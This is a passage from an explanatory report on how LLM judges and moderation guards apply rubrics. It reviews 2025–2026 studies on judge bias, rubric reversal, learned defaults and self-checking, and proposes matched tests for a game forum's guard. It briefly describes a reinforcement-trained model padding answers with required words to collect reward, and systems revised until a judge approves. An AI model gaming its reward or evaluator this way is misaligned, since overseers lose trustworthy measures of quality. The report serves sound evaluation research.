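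A test set can hide such a preference if the feature the judge favors usually coincides with the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. They were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, but only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half. The forum should make sure that many of its test drafts contain a useful second tip.

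Ideally, a judge reverses its preference when the rubric changes. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should give details, so the same two answers should rank differently for each. They built a test from 50 written principles and 1,002 rankings of answers, and found that existing reward models, which score answers during training, adapted poorly to new principles.

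### Several criteria that conflict

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, measured how well 25 models judged answers about images on separate criteria. People compared two answers to each of 425 prompts, one criterion at a time, and agreed well (κ was 0.72 for open-ended tasks and 0.81 for reasoning tasks). For 315 prompts, the better answer depended on the criterion. The models also saw one criterion at a time. The best of them was o4-mini:

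| o4-mini's results | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single criterion, on average | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| Correct on every criterion for a prompt | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| Correct on both of two conflicting criteria | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| Named different winners at least once where criteria conflicted | 64.6% | 83.5% |

The low figures in the second row, which Xiong and colleagues emphasise as a sign that judges struggle with multiple criteria, mainly reflect the number of criteria. The prompts have about 3.3 criteria each. If errors were independent, a judge would get every criterion right on 0.697^3.3 ≈ 30% of open-ended tasks and 49% of reasoning tasks. The actual scores are slightly higher.

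If o4-mini's errors were independent, it would get both of two conflicting criteria right about 49% of the time on open-ended tasks, but it did so only 43% of the time. The last row also implies that it named the same winner on every criterion for 35% of the open-ended prompts with a conflict. With three criteria, coin tosses would do that only 25% of the time. An overall impression of the better answer apparently carried over from one criterion to another, even though the model judged them separately. UnifiedReward-7B, trained specifically to judge, named a single winner for 83.5% of these prompts. On reasoning tasks, o4-mini's score on conflicts was almost exactly what independent errors would give.

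One of the reasoning criteria was conciseness, which goes against the usual preference for longer answers. o4-mini agreed with people on 88.1% of those comparisons, more than on any other criterion. GPT-4o agreed on 84.4%, and the weakest model on 54.1%. Length largely decides this criterion, as Xiong and colleagues note, so it may be an easy one. Still, good judges can evidently favor the more concise answer when the prompt asks only about conciseness. Feuer and colleagues tested different models, but those judges neglected conciseness in their overall verdicts, which suggests that the forum should ask about criterion 5 separately.

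These scores probably understate how well judges do on ordinary material. Xiong and colleagues removed many of the easy cases by discarding every pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. Newer models may also do better.

### Reversing the rubric or the answer

A more direct test changes either the rubric or the answer and keeps the other fixed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) first tested how well verdicts could be predicted without the answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether other models' answers met the clinician-written criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. It scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, even after adjustments for the imbalance between passes and failures.

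That result is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others. Most answers will be polite, for example, but few will name the right drug and starting dose.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further experiments. In one, they kept the criterion the same and compared two answers, one written to satisfy it and one to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

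These are poor results, but some unchanged verdicts may have been correct. If a criterion requires the right dose and its reversal requires a wrong one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the test answers and the reversed criteria, and the researchers describe checking them only qualitatively. The judge was small and already old by 2026, so the percentages don't predict how a current large model would perform.

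Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested stronger judges with a cleaner change. They kept the criteria but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. A score s on the reversed scale corresponds to 6 − s on the usual one. As a baseline, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice and calculated:

drop = agreement between two identical runs − agreement after reversal

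The table shows five of the seven judges on a set of news summaries:

| Judge | Same grade when repeated | Same grade after reversal | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 look equally good after the reversal, but Gemma-4-31B was much more consistent before it, so the reversal affected it more. Across five test sets, the drop exceeded two points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test set. Kim and colleagues conclude that no judge was fully immune. The results also suggest that the judges mostly followed an unfamiliar scale. A judge that kept giving its usual numbers after the reversal would match its earlier grade only when that grade was 3, and these judges matched far more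 often.

Averaging the grades from both directions slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but it doubles the cost of grading.

An answer key can conflict with a judge's knowledge as well as its habits. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the key. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the key. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and its largest drop on any of the four question sets was 2.8 points. Newer judges may therefore comply much better, though a wrong fact in an answer key is only one kind of unfamiliar rule.

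### Stable verdicts and panels of judges

Small changes in a judge's setup can also affect its verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. When the models classified 600 answers as accurate or not, design changes rarely affected how often they were right. But a detailed prompt lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could change it by up to 56.1. So two judges can be about equally accurate but make opposite errors, with one accepting inaccurate answers and the other rejecting accurate ones.

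Some operators use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) examined panels of 5 to 17 judges on five test sets, and found that the majority was wrong in 19% to 37% of cases. They wanted to predict which verdicts were unreliable without knowing the correct answers. To do this, they swapped the order of the two answers on some of the test sets, or changed the rubric to a stricter one or one that asked for evidence first. They then modelled p, the probability that judge j gives to answer A on item i under condition c:

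logit(p) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + δ_jc + error

Here, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and qᵢ is the panel's shared preference. For each judge, aⱼ measures how strongly it follows that preference, and bⱼ is its general lean towards answer A. The effect of a changed order or rubric is δ_c for the whole panel, plus δ_jc for that judge.

The researchers calculated a risk score from the panel's uncertainty, each judge's disagreement with the others, and the size of the order and rubric effects. Keeping only the half of verdicts with the lowest risk cut the error rate from 34% to 20% for chatbot conversations and from 23% to 6% for multiple-choice questions. The score can therefore help decide which verdicts people should review. But it beat the best of four simpler measures by less than three points on every test set, so checking sensitivity to the rubric added only a little.

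Stability also doesn't prove that a judge is correct. Ba and colleagues warn that judges may agree because they share training data and biases. If every judge on the forum's panel favored a second tip, the panel's verdicts on criterion 5 would be unanimous and stable but wrong.

### Judging well and doing well

People may have a model check its own work because they assume that judging is easier than doing. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares the two in tests of pragmatic language, which concerns what people assume or imply beyond the literal words. For example, a good answer to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there isn't one. Each model acted as a speaker, which had to produce a suitable response, and as a judge of responses to the same items. Three of the 14 models took the tests on false assumptions, and all 14 took the other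 two tests, on choosing words such as "the" or "a" and on logical deduction.

Many models did better as judges than as speakers. On one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral-7B responded correctly only 2% of the time but judged more than 30% of responses correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better as speakers when the task was to choose between words. Both chose perfectly but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly, respectively.

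The comparison is not entirely fair. In the tests on false assumptions, the judge's prompt stated the false assumption, while the speaker had to notice it. In the deduction test, the judge could guess between true and false, but the speaker had to name a colour. Formatting also distorts some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge of deductions, but the researchers' software could read only 5% of its verdicts.

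How well a model can check itself depends less on its average scores than on whether it misjudges the same items it responds to incorrectly. On one set of false assumptions, GPT-4o responded correctly to 97.1% of the items it judged correctly, but to only 3.0% of those it misjudged. Unless it judged more than 97% of the items correctly, most of its wrong responses were on items it also misjudged. A self-check would probably miss those errors.

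The word-choice test gave the opposite result. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64.4% of the items it judged correctly and 100% of those it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß see this as a mismatch between the two abilities, but it is promising for self-checking because GPT-4o correctly judged every item for which it chose the wrong word. However, it might also reject some of its correct choices.

An operator who wants a model to review its own verdicts should therefore measure how many wrong verdicts it corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that if a system revises its work until the judge approves, the judge's approval is no longer independent evidence of quality. It also argues that a panel of models doesn't solve this, because developers can train a system against the whole panel. If a chatbot wrote the forum's tips and revised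 them until the judge passed them, people would still have to check a sample.

### Which rubrics suit a judge

The case for judges is strongest when a criterion is specific and the judge can check it against something in the prompt. With ordinary answer keys, the judges in Lee and colleagues' main results were almost always more than 90% accurate. Exam marking is similar. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied judges in pairwise comparisons, and found biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. A marker that awards points for defined criteria doesn't compare answers.

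Kim and colleagues' results suggest the same. For six of their seven judges, reversing the scale had the least effect on grades for whether a summary's claims agreed with the article, and the most on grades for coherence or relevance. But this pattern is only a rough guide, because safety was among the most affected qualities on another test set even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

There is less reason to trust a judge on a broad criterion such as "clear", partly because people disagree about it too. In Multi-Crit, the best proprietary models did better on criteria where the human annotators agreed more (r = 0.73 across nine criteria).

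A judge can still misapply a specific criterion if it is unusual. An answer key is about as specific as a rubric can be, yet GPT-4o got half of its verdicts wrong when the key contradicted what it had learned in training. Good results on familiar criteria are therefore weak evidence of how a judge will apply criterion 5.

### When overall agreement hides one criterion

Suppose the judge and the forum's moderators separately apply the five criteria to 100 drafts, with these invented results:

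| Criterion | Drafts on which they agree |
|---|---|
| Correct | 96 |
| On topic | 97 |
| Polite | 95 |
| No story revealed | 94 |
| Only one tip | 58 |
| All criteria | 440 of 500 decisions (88%) |

The judge agrees poorly with the moderators on criterion 5, although the forum might let it work alone because its overall agreement is 88%. The moderators found more than one tip in 70 of the 100 drafts, and the judge passed 40 of those. It also wrongly failed 2 of the 30 drafts that had only one tip. It therefore agreed with the moderators on 58 drafts, and Cohen's κ for the criterion is just 0.27. A judge that failed every draft would have agreed with them on 70.

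The same thing happens in real evaluations. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) had two model judges sort 600 outputs by the kind of reasoning error they contained. The judges agreed on 71.3% of outputs overall and 90.3% of those with no error, but on only 7.7% of those with "overcounting", or continuing to calculate after reaching the right answer. They never agreed on "confidence snowballing", in which an early mistake silently spreads. Two people had applied the same categories to a sample and agreed closely (κ = 0.906), so the categories as a whole were clear enough for people to use.

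To test criterion 5 on its own, the forum can add a useful second tip to drafts that have one. The judge should then fail these drafts on criterion 5 and leave its other answers unchanged. The forum can then change the criterion to require at least two tips, which should reverse the verdicts on both versions, as in a flip pair.

The moderators should check the altered drafts first, because a badly built test can make a good judge look bad. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that its own test reused responses with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half the preference items. One judge also refused to answer a quarter of the questions about relevance, while another answered all of them. The forum should count refusals separately, since a refusal is neither a pass nor a misreading of the rubric.

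## Test whether learned defaults override the rule

Removing or reversing a rule can show that it had too little effect on a verdict, but not why. One possible cause is that training made a different answer so likely that the rule in the prompt could not outweigh it.

A guard that has to answer "flag" or "allow" gives each word a probability. Suppose that without rule 3, the forum's guard gives "allow" a probability of 99% for post C, which names a ranked player in mid-match. The odds against flagging are 99 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the rule's effect is simply added:

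log-odds of "flag" with the rule = log-odds without it + effect of the rule

Rule 3 therefore has to multiply the odds of "flag" by more than 99 before flagging becomes the more likely verdict. If the guard would have flagged a post anyway, a rule against that post doesn't need to change the verdict. The numbers are invented, but they show how a guard could follow one rule and not another that is just as short and clear.

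If learned defaults override unfamiliar rules, models should do worse on rules that conflict with their defaults than on equally long and difficult rules that agree with them. Many experiments can't test this properly because their unfamiliar rules are also longer or harder.

### New constraints

IFEval, a test from 2023, gives models ordinary writing tasks with 25 types of added constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, kept the task but wrote 58 new types of constraint. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the resulting test, IFBench.

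Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than a general skill. But the researchers also looked for constraints that would be challenging. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Most people would find these harder than a minimum word count, so the fall in scores reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. The scores are also out of date. In Vasileva's later writing tests, which used different constraints, GPT-5.5 almost always met a single constraint.

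The training experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues are more informative. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program checked each answer and rewarded the model for the constraints it met. The training covered IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Because the IFBench constraints were still new to the model, it must have learned something that carried over, perhaps skills such as counting and copying. This suggests that part of its original problem was a lack of skill.

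Another experiment isolates the effect of familiarity by changing the training and keeping the test the same. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained only on different numbers consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. The test's difficulty can't explain this gap because all the models took the same test. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

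Other kinds of variety also helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per instruction gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval never combines more than three and IFBench never more than two. The researchers also tried leaving out whole categories of constraint. Results fell most without length or keyword constraints and barely changed without letter case or format constraints, probably because the starting model was already better at case and format and had less left to learn.

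### New rule systems

CL-bench tests whether a model can learn a whole body of new rules or facts from its prompt, rather than a single constraint that changes one feature of an answer. SafePyramid's invented frameworks are based on the same idea. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 of these bodies, called contexts, with 1,899 tasks based on them. Some contexts are fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country. Others are altered versions of real material, or come from niche or very recent sources.

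Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so general knowledge alone is rarely enough. With the context, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. These results are from February 2026, and newer models may do much better.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer has to meet all of them. If every task had that many criteria and failures were independent, GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% would correspond to meeting each criterion about 92% of the time, since 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.917. The real figure is probably lower because failures tend to occur together, but the score doesn't mean that the model failed to learn three quarters of the material.

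Dou and colleagues also classified the failures. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3% of its failed answers and misused it in 61.5% (some answers did both). Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the context less often, but every model misused it in 60% to 66% of its failed answers. Better models therefore seem to find the relevant rule more often but still have trouble applying it.

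Neither category shows that a learned default took over. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and demanded a function to bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual had no such function. It then wrote a delivery plan without the airspace request the manual required, and never filled in the drone or its destination. The model could have left these out because of a learned default, but it could equally have lost track of them in a long input.

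Novelty alone can't account for the CL-bench scores. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks on new legal and regulatory rules, but most solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems, even though the prompt supplied the rules in both cases. Scores also fell as inputs grew longer. Only some of the contexts contradict what a model has learned, and the overall score combines these with contexts that only add new information. CL-bench therefore measures an ability operators need, working from a long and unfamiliar document, but it can't show how much harm learned defaults do.

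### Redefined words

The default for a redefined word is its usual meaning. Researchers earlier studied such defaults with flipped labels, where the examples in a prompt might call favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) cites Wei and colleagues (2023) as evidence that models may rely on a label's usual meaning instead of its new one.

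In their own experiment, they told Qwen2.5-14B, a small and fairly old model, to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They then gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray" and measured the probability of each of the two words coming next. Over 870 ordered pairs of words, this one-sentence instruction overcame a very strong default, raising the average probability of the new word from 0% to 59% and lowering that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

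Adding an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" after the redefinition was enough to make the model prefer "mouse" again. The same sentence had little effect without the redefinition. A sentence that used "letter" in the new way left the preference almost unchanged.

The return to "mouse" shouldn't count as a broken rule, because the instruction was about how to read "letter" and didn't forbid the model to write "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that they asked for an interpretation but measured which word the model produced. Still, their result suggests a useful test for guards, because the content under review comes after the policy and may use the policy's terms in their everyday sense. The forum could add "Not coaching anyone, just watching!" to post C, which would still break rule 1. If the guard now allowed the post, the everyday use of "coaching" would be a likely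 reason.

### Rules that oppose a habit

The most direct way to find a model's default is to leave the rule out and see what the model does. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness-IF* with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. They gave nine models tasks with the rule left out, and labelled the rule as opposing the default if the models tended to act against it. Where they lacked this evidence, they labelled the rule by judgement.

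All 12 models in the main test did worse on the opposing rules than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points and 5.8 on average. These gaps understate the difference between the opposing rules and the others, because the overall score includes the opposing rules, which make up about 52% of the verdicts. If that share was the same for every model, the average difference was about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 78.6% of the opposing rules and about 94% of the others.

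Overlooked rules can also produce this gap, so it doesn't prove that defaults outweighed the rules. Suppose a model overlooks one rule in ten, whatever the rule requires, and follows all the others. It will still satisfy many of the overlooked rules that match its habits but few of those that oppose them, so its scores will show a gap. The cause matters to an operator because making a rule more prominent may help if the model overlooks it, but not if the model reads it and acts against it.

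The opposing rules may also have been harder. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, came closer to separating these effects by using each model's own unconstrained answer to a question as its baseline. A ban on bullet points opposes the default if that answer had bullet points, and agrees with it if it didn't. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B 5,000 instructions with three format rules each, and also gave it each rule separately:

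| Rules met by Qwen3.6-27B | One rule at a time | Three rules together |
|---|---|---|
| Rule opposes the baseline | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| Rule agrees with the baseline | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| Difference, in points | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Even with only one rule to follow, the model broke 13.2% of the rules that opposed its baseline and 8.7% of those that agreed with it, so the number of rules can't explain the difference. Even if the model's defaults caused the entire difference, they would account for only about a third of its failures on opposing rules. Adding more rules lowered compliance with both kinds of rule and slightly narrowed the gap.

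Some uncertainty remains because Gao and colleagues used only one unconstrained answer per question, which may not have been typical. They also removed the instructions that were easiest for models, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested stronger conflicts in *Inverse IFEval*. They listed habits that developers teach during post-training, such as answering correctly and writing tidy lists, and wrote 1,012 questions that required models to break them. In one, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using paragraphs or lists. In another, it must get exactly five of ten easy questions right. The best model, o3, scored about 76%, and some others below 40%.

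The results for two versions of Qwen3-235B, on the English questions, show why an overall score is hard to interpret:

| Type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Give wrong answers on purpose | 21.9% | 58.4% |
| Use an unusual format | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Include deliberate mistakes in the text | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| Write code without comments | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Notice that the question is faulty | 34.8% | 5.9% |

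Reasoning helped a lot with the first three types. Leaving comments out of code also goes against a habit, but the model did it well with or without reasoning, so opposing a habit doesn't always make a rule hard to follow. Questions that require deliberate mistakes often also require an exact number of them, which is hard in itself.

The faulty questions contain no unusual rule. For example, one asks for the result of a simple calculation but offers only wrong answers. A model fails if it picks one without objecting, and the version with reasoning almost always failed. Here the model relied too much on the prompt, which is the opposite of letting a default override it.

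### Familiar problems with one detail changed

Altered riddles offer a better control for difficulty. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that ordinary counting gives the answer. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles, nearly identical in wording and length, and gave them to nine models and 100 people.

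| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered versions much easier, so difficulty and length are unlikely to explain the models' errors. In about nine out of ten of those errors, the models responded as if the removed trick were still there.

The researchers also tested the role of memory more directly by giving the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. When a model knew a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version, as the default explanation predicts. Many other experiments don't measure how well the model had learned the default.

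However, the models answered without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still usually handled the altered riddles correctly. The prompt also didn't give the models a rule to follow. Asking how something is possible hints at a trick, although the same wording didn't mislead most of the people tested.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning protects models from such mistakes. They altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles, often making the puzzles trivial. In the problem that gives rise to the Fibonacci sequence, for example, pairs of rabbits keep breeding. The altered version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence.

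The researchers also had another model check whether the early part of each answer took account of the altered condition. The table shows the results for the 80 puzzles, without and with reasoning:

| Model | Took account of the condition | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% / 96% | 68% / 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% / 97% | 65% / 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 80% / 97% | 54% / 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% / 80% | 73% / 53% |
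| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 94% | 66% / 66% |

With reasoning, the two Qwen3 models took account of the condition more often but solved far fewer puzzles. This looks like understanding a rule and then misapplying it, and the drop is unlikely to be due to overlooking the condition. But Gemini and DeepSeek solved almost as many puzzles with reasoning as without it, although DeepSeek took account of the condition more often.

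Jang and colleagues prefer a score that counts only answers that took account of the condition, but this score may favour the models without reasoning. The checker compared the first 15 paragraphs of each answer with the correct solution. A short answer may have reached its conclusion within those paragraphs, so wrong answers could drop out of the score more often for models that wrote less. The percentages for all answers, shown in the table, avoid this problem.

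Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, so some of its errors may have come from treating odd conditions as mistakes. This is sometimes sensible, since users make typing errors, but it is risky when applying a policy, because a guard might "correct" a strange rule that the operator wrote on purpose.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) found that models had much less trouble when the strange rule was explicit and the task was simple. Models read the results of a penalty shootout with five shots per team and named the winner. In one version, teams scored by missing the net, but the prompt was nearly the same length and the models had to count the same number of shots.

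| Average accuracy, no solved examples in the prompt | Usual scoring | Points for missing |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap models without reasoning | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Seven more expensive models without reasoning | 93.7% | 84.6% |
| Two reasoning models | 100% | 100% |

A model that ignored the rule change would name the wrong winner in every match except a draw. Each shot had an even chance of going in, so about a quarter of matches should be draws, and such a model would score about 25%. Most models scored far higher. The weakest, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% to 48%, which suggests that it often used the ordinary scoring. Adding three solved matches to the prompt made most models less accurate. With those examples, the reasoning models averaged 99% with the usual scoring and 91% with points for missing.

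These experiments don't show that reasoning generally strengthens or weakens defaults. Reasoning helped with most of the explicit rules in *Inverse IFEval*, and the reasoning models in *Absurd World* made no mistakes when the prompt had no solved examples. The models that reverted to a familiar solution were working on famous problems with one altered condition. A long solution may give a model more chances to revert to one it remembers. A guard seldom has a whole memorised solution to revert to, but a policy that closely resembles a well-known platform's rules, with one exception added, might create the same risk.

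### When the prompt gets too much weight

Some rules require a model to set aside one thing it knows while still using the rest. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

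In one test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes. When the prompt's premise agreed with what the models had learned in training, accuracy was at least 90%. When the premise added something new, such as rain making a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to 60–75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is surprising for GPT-5, which nearly always followed wrong answer keys in the tests by Lee and colleagues. This may be because a judge with an answer key only has to compare two pieces of text, while these questions combine a false premise with real knowledge. Some of the questions are also debatable. A careful person might also hesitate over the one where the model must assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then say whether excessive rain helps cacti grow.

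Suppose the forum declared that a match counts as finished once one team has lost its base. The guard would have to override its usual definition of a finished match but still use its knowledge of the game to recognise advice. If it applies the new definition correctly in simple questions but not when checking posts for advice, the difficulty may be in combining the definition with that knowledge.

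According to Yamin and colleagues, a model may ignore the premise and answer from memory, or it may follow the prompt blindly and fail to use knowledge it still needs. The second failure also appeared in a model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on constraints. When given a question about a flower shop's profits and a list of words to include, the model filled its answer with the required words, over and over. Its training had rewarded meeting the constraints regardless of the answer's quality.

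An operator therefore can't fix every misapplied rule by making the model rely more on its prompt, because the guard's prompt contains the post as well as the policy. A guard that relies too heavily on its prompt might accept a post's claim to be about a practice match even when the forum's records show a league match.

### Whether well-learned rules are harder to overturn

The more often a model has seen a rule in training, the harder that rule plausibly is to overturn. This is hard to check in a commercial model because its training data is too large and mostly secret. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models from scratch on 9 million written-out puzzle games, so they knew exactly how often each rule appeared.

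In these games, a key normally opens a chest but fails 20% of the time by bad luck. Occasionally the rule has changed, and only a hammer works. If the prior probability of a change is v, then the probability that the rule has changed after k failures of the key is:

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

With v = 5%, this gives the hammer a probability of 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The scripted player that generated the games switched tools with these probabilities. The trained models came close, giving the hammer 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Seeing a rule often did not make the models persist with it after failures. They changed their behaviour less with each failure for rules that had appeared in only 900 games than for more common ones.

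So repetition alone didn't make a default hard to override. It mattered more whether the training games also included examples of setting the rule aside. When the researchers made timely switches rare in those games, the models rarely switched. If the right switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, reinforcement learning on the standard budget failed to teach it in any of 90 runs and made the models even less likely to switch. They kept earning rewards with the key and almost never had a chance to earn one with the hammer. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

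These models are far smaller than any working guard, and the evidence against a rule came from failed actions rather than a written policy. The result is a reason to doubt the simple assumption, but it doesn't measure how real guards behave. It suggests that how often insults were treated as violations in a model's training data may matter less than whether the data also included policies that allowed them.

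### A matched test for the forum

To test whether a default causes its guard's errors, the forum needs to change the default's direction and keep everything else as similar as possible. *Absurd World* shows how to do this with a rule of fixed length, and Fascendini and colleagues show the value of having people take the same test. Comparing results on a familiar policy and a completely new one would not be enough, because the new one might just be harder.

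The operator can start by running the guard without rule 3 to see which posts it would flag anyway. It can then try three versions of the policy:

| Version | Change | Example of a post that breaks rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | "Varga is playing on the east server right now." |
| Matched | In rule 3, "Naming" becomes "Insulting" | "Varga is a useless clown tonight." |
| New term | "Live coaching" becomes "a type K post" in all three rules | "Varga is playing on the east server right now." |

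The first two versions are the same length and require the same reasoning. In both, a post without advice counts as live coaching, which rule 1 bans. But by default, the guard probably allows the friendly post and flags the insult. If it judges the insults correctly but not the friendly posts, its default is a likely cause. The operator should require it to cite rule 1 in both cases, because a guard that flags every insult would otherwise seem to have applied the policy.

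If the guard also cites the wrong rule for the insults, the chain from rule 3 to rule 1 may be causing the errors. If it does better with "type K post", the everyday meaning of "coaching" was probably contributing to its mistakes, and the forum could use the new term. If it does no better, an invented name would only make the policy harder for members to read.

To test the effect of length separately, the operator can add rules about unrelated subjects to each version. Each version needs plenty of posts, because with 50 posts per version and an accuracy of around 80%, a difference of 8 points is no larger than one standard error and could easily be chance. Moderators should also label the posts under all three versions. If they too make more mistakes with the friendly posts than with the insults, the original rule may be confusing for people as well as the guard.

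## Test whether the model holds the right answer without giving it

A model may misapply a rule because of a learned default. It may also work out the right verdict, or have the information it needs, and then output something else. Both can happen at once, since a default may replace the right verdict, but they call for different tests. A follow-up question or a separate classifier might recover the right answer only if it is somewhere in the model's reasoning or its internal numbers.

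### A correct calculation followed by the wrong choice

The simplest place to look is the text a model writes before its answer. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with a bandit task, which takes its name from slot machines. The player presses one of several buttons each round, without knowing their average payouts. Pressing the best button so far is tempting, but an untried one may pay more. A standard method gives each button a value:

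value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses and is infinite for an untried button. The player always presses the button with the highest value.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model, to write down this method, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 rounds. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, which happened in 87% of rounds (89% according to their appendix). But they report that the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time and the "greedy" one, the best of those it had already tried, 58% of the time.

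Schmied and colleagues describe these as shares of the rounds with a correct calculation. They look more like shares of all rounds, because the row of results they come from adds up to 87%. If so, the model acted greedily in about two thirds of the rounds it had calculated correctly and chose the right action in about a quarter. The greedy share is then close to the 64% in the paper's introduction.

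They call this the knowing-doing gap, but the model in their published example showed little sign of knowing the right choice and never stated it. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It correctly wrote that the others had infinite values, and said it would explore them later. A few lines later, it contradicted this by declaring that green had the highest value, and pressed green.

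All the greedy errors came from passing over untried buttons, because once the player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the right choice are the same. In a separate experiment that made the model try every button first, its results came close to those of the standard method.

The equivalent on the game forum would be a guard that writes "naming Varga counts as live coaching under rule 3" and then "the post gives no advice, so it is allowed". An operator can find such contradictions by reading the guard's reasoning, if the guard writes any.

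### Mentioning the right step without choosing it

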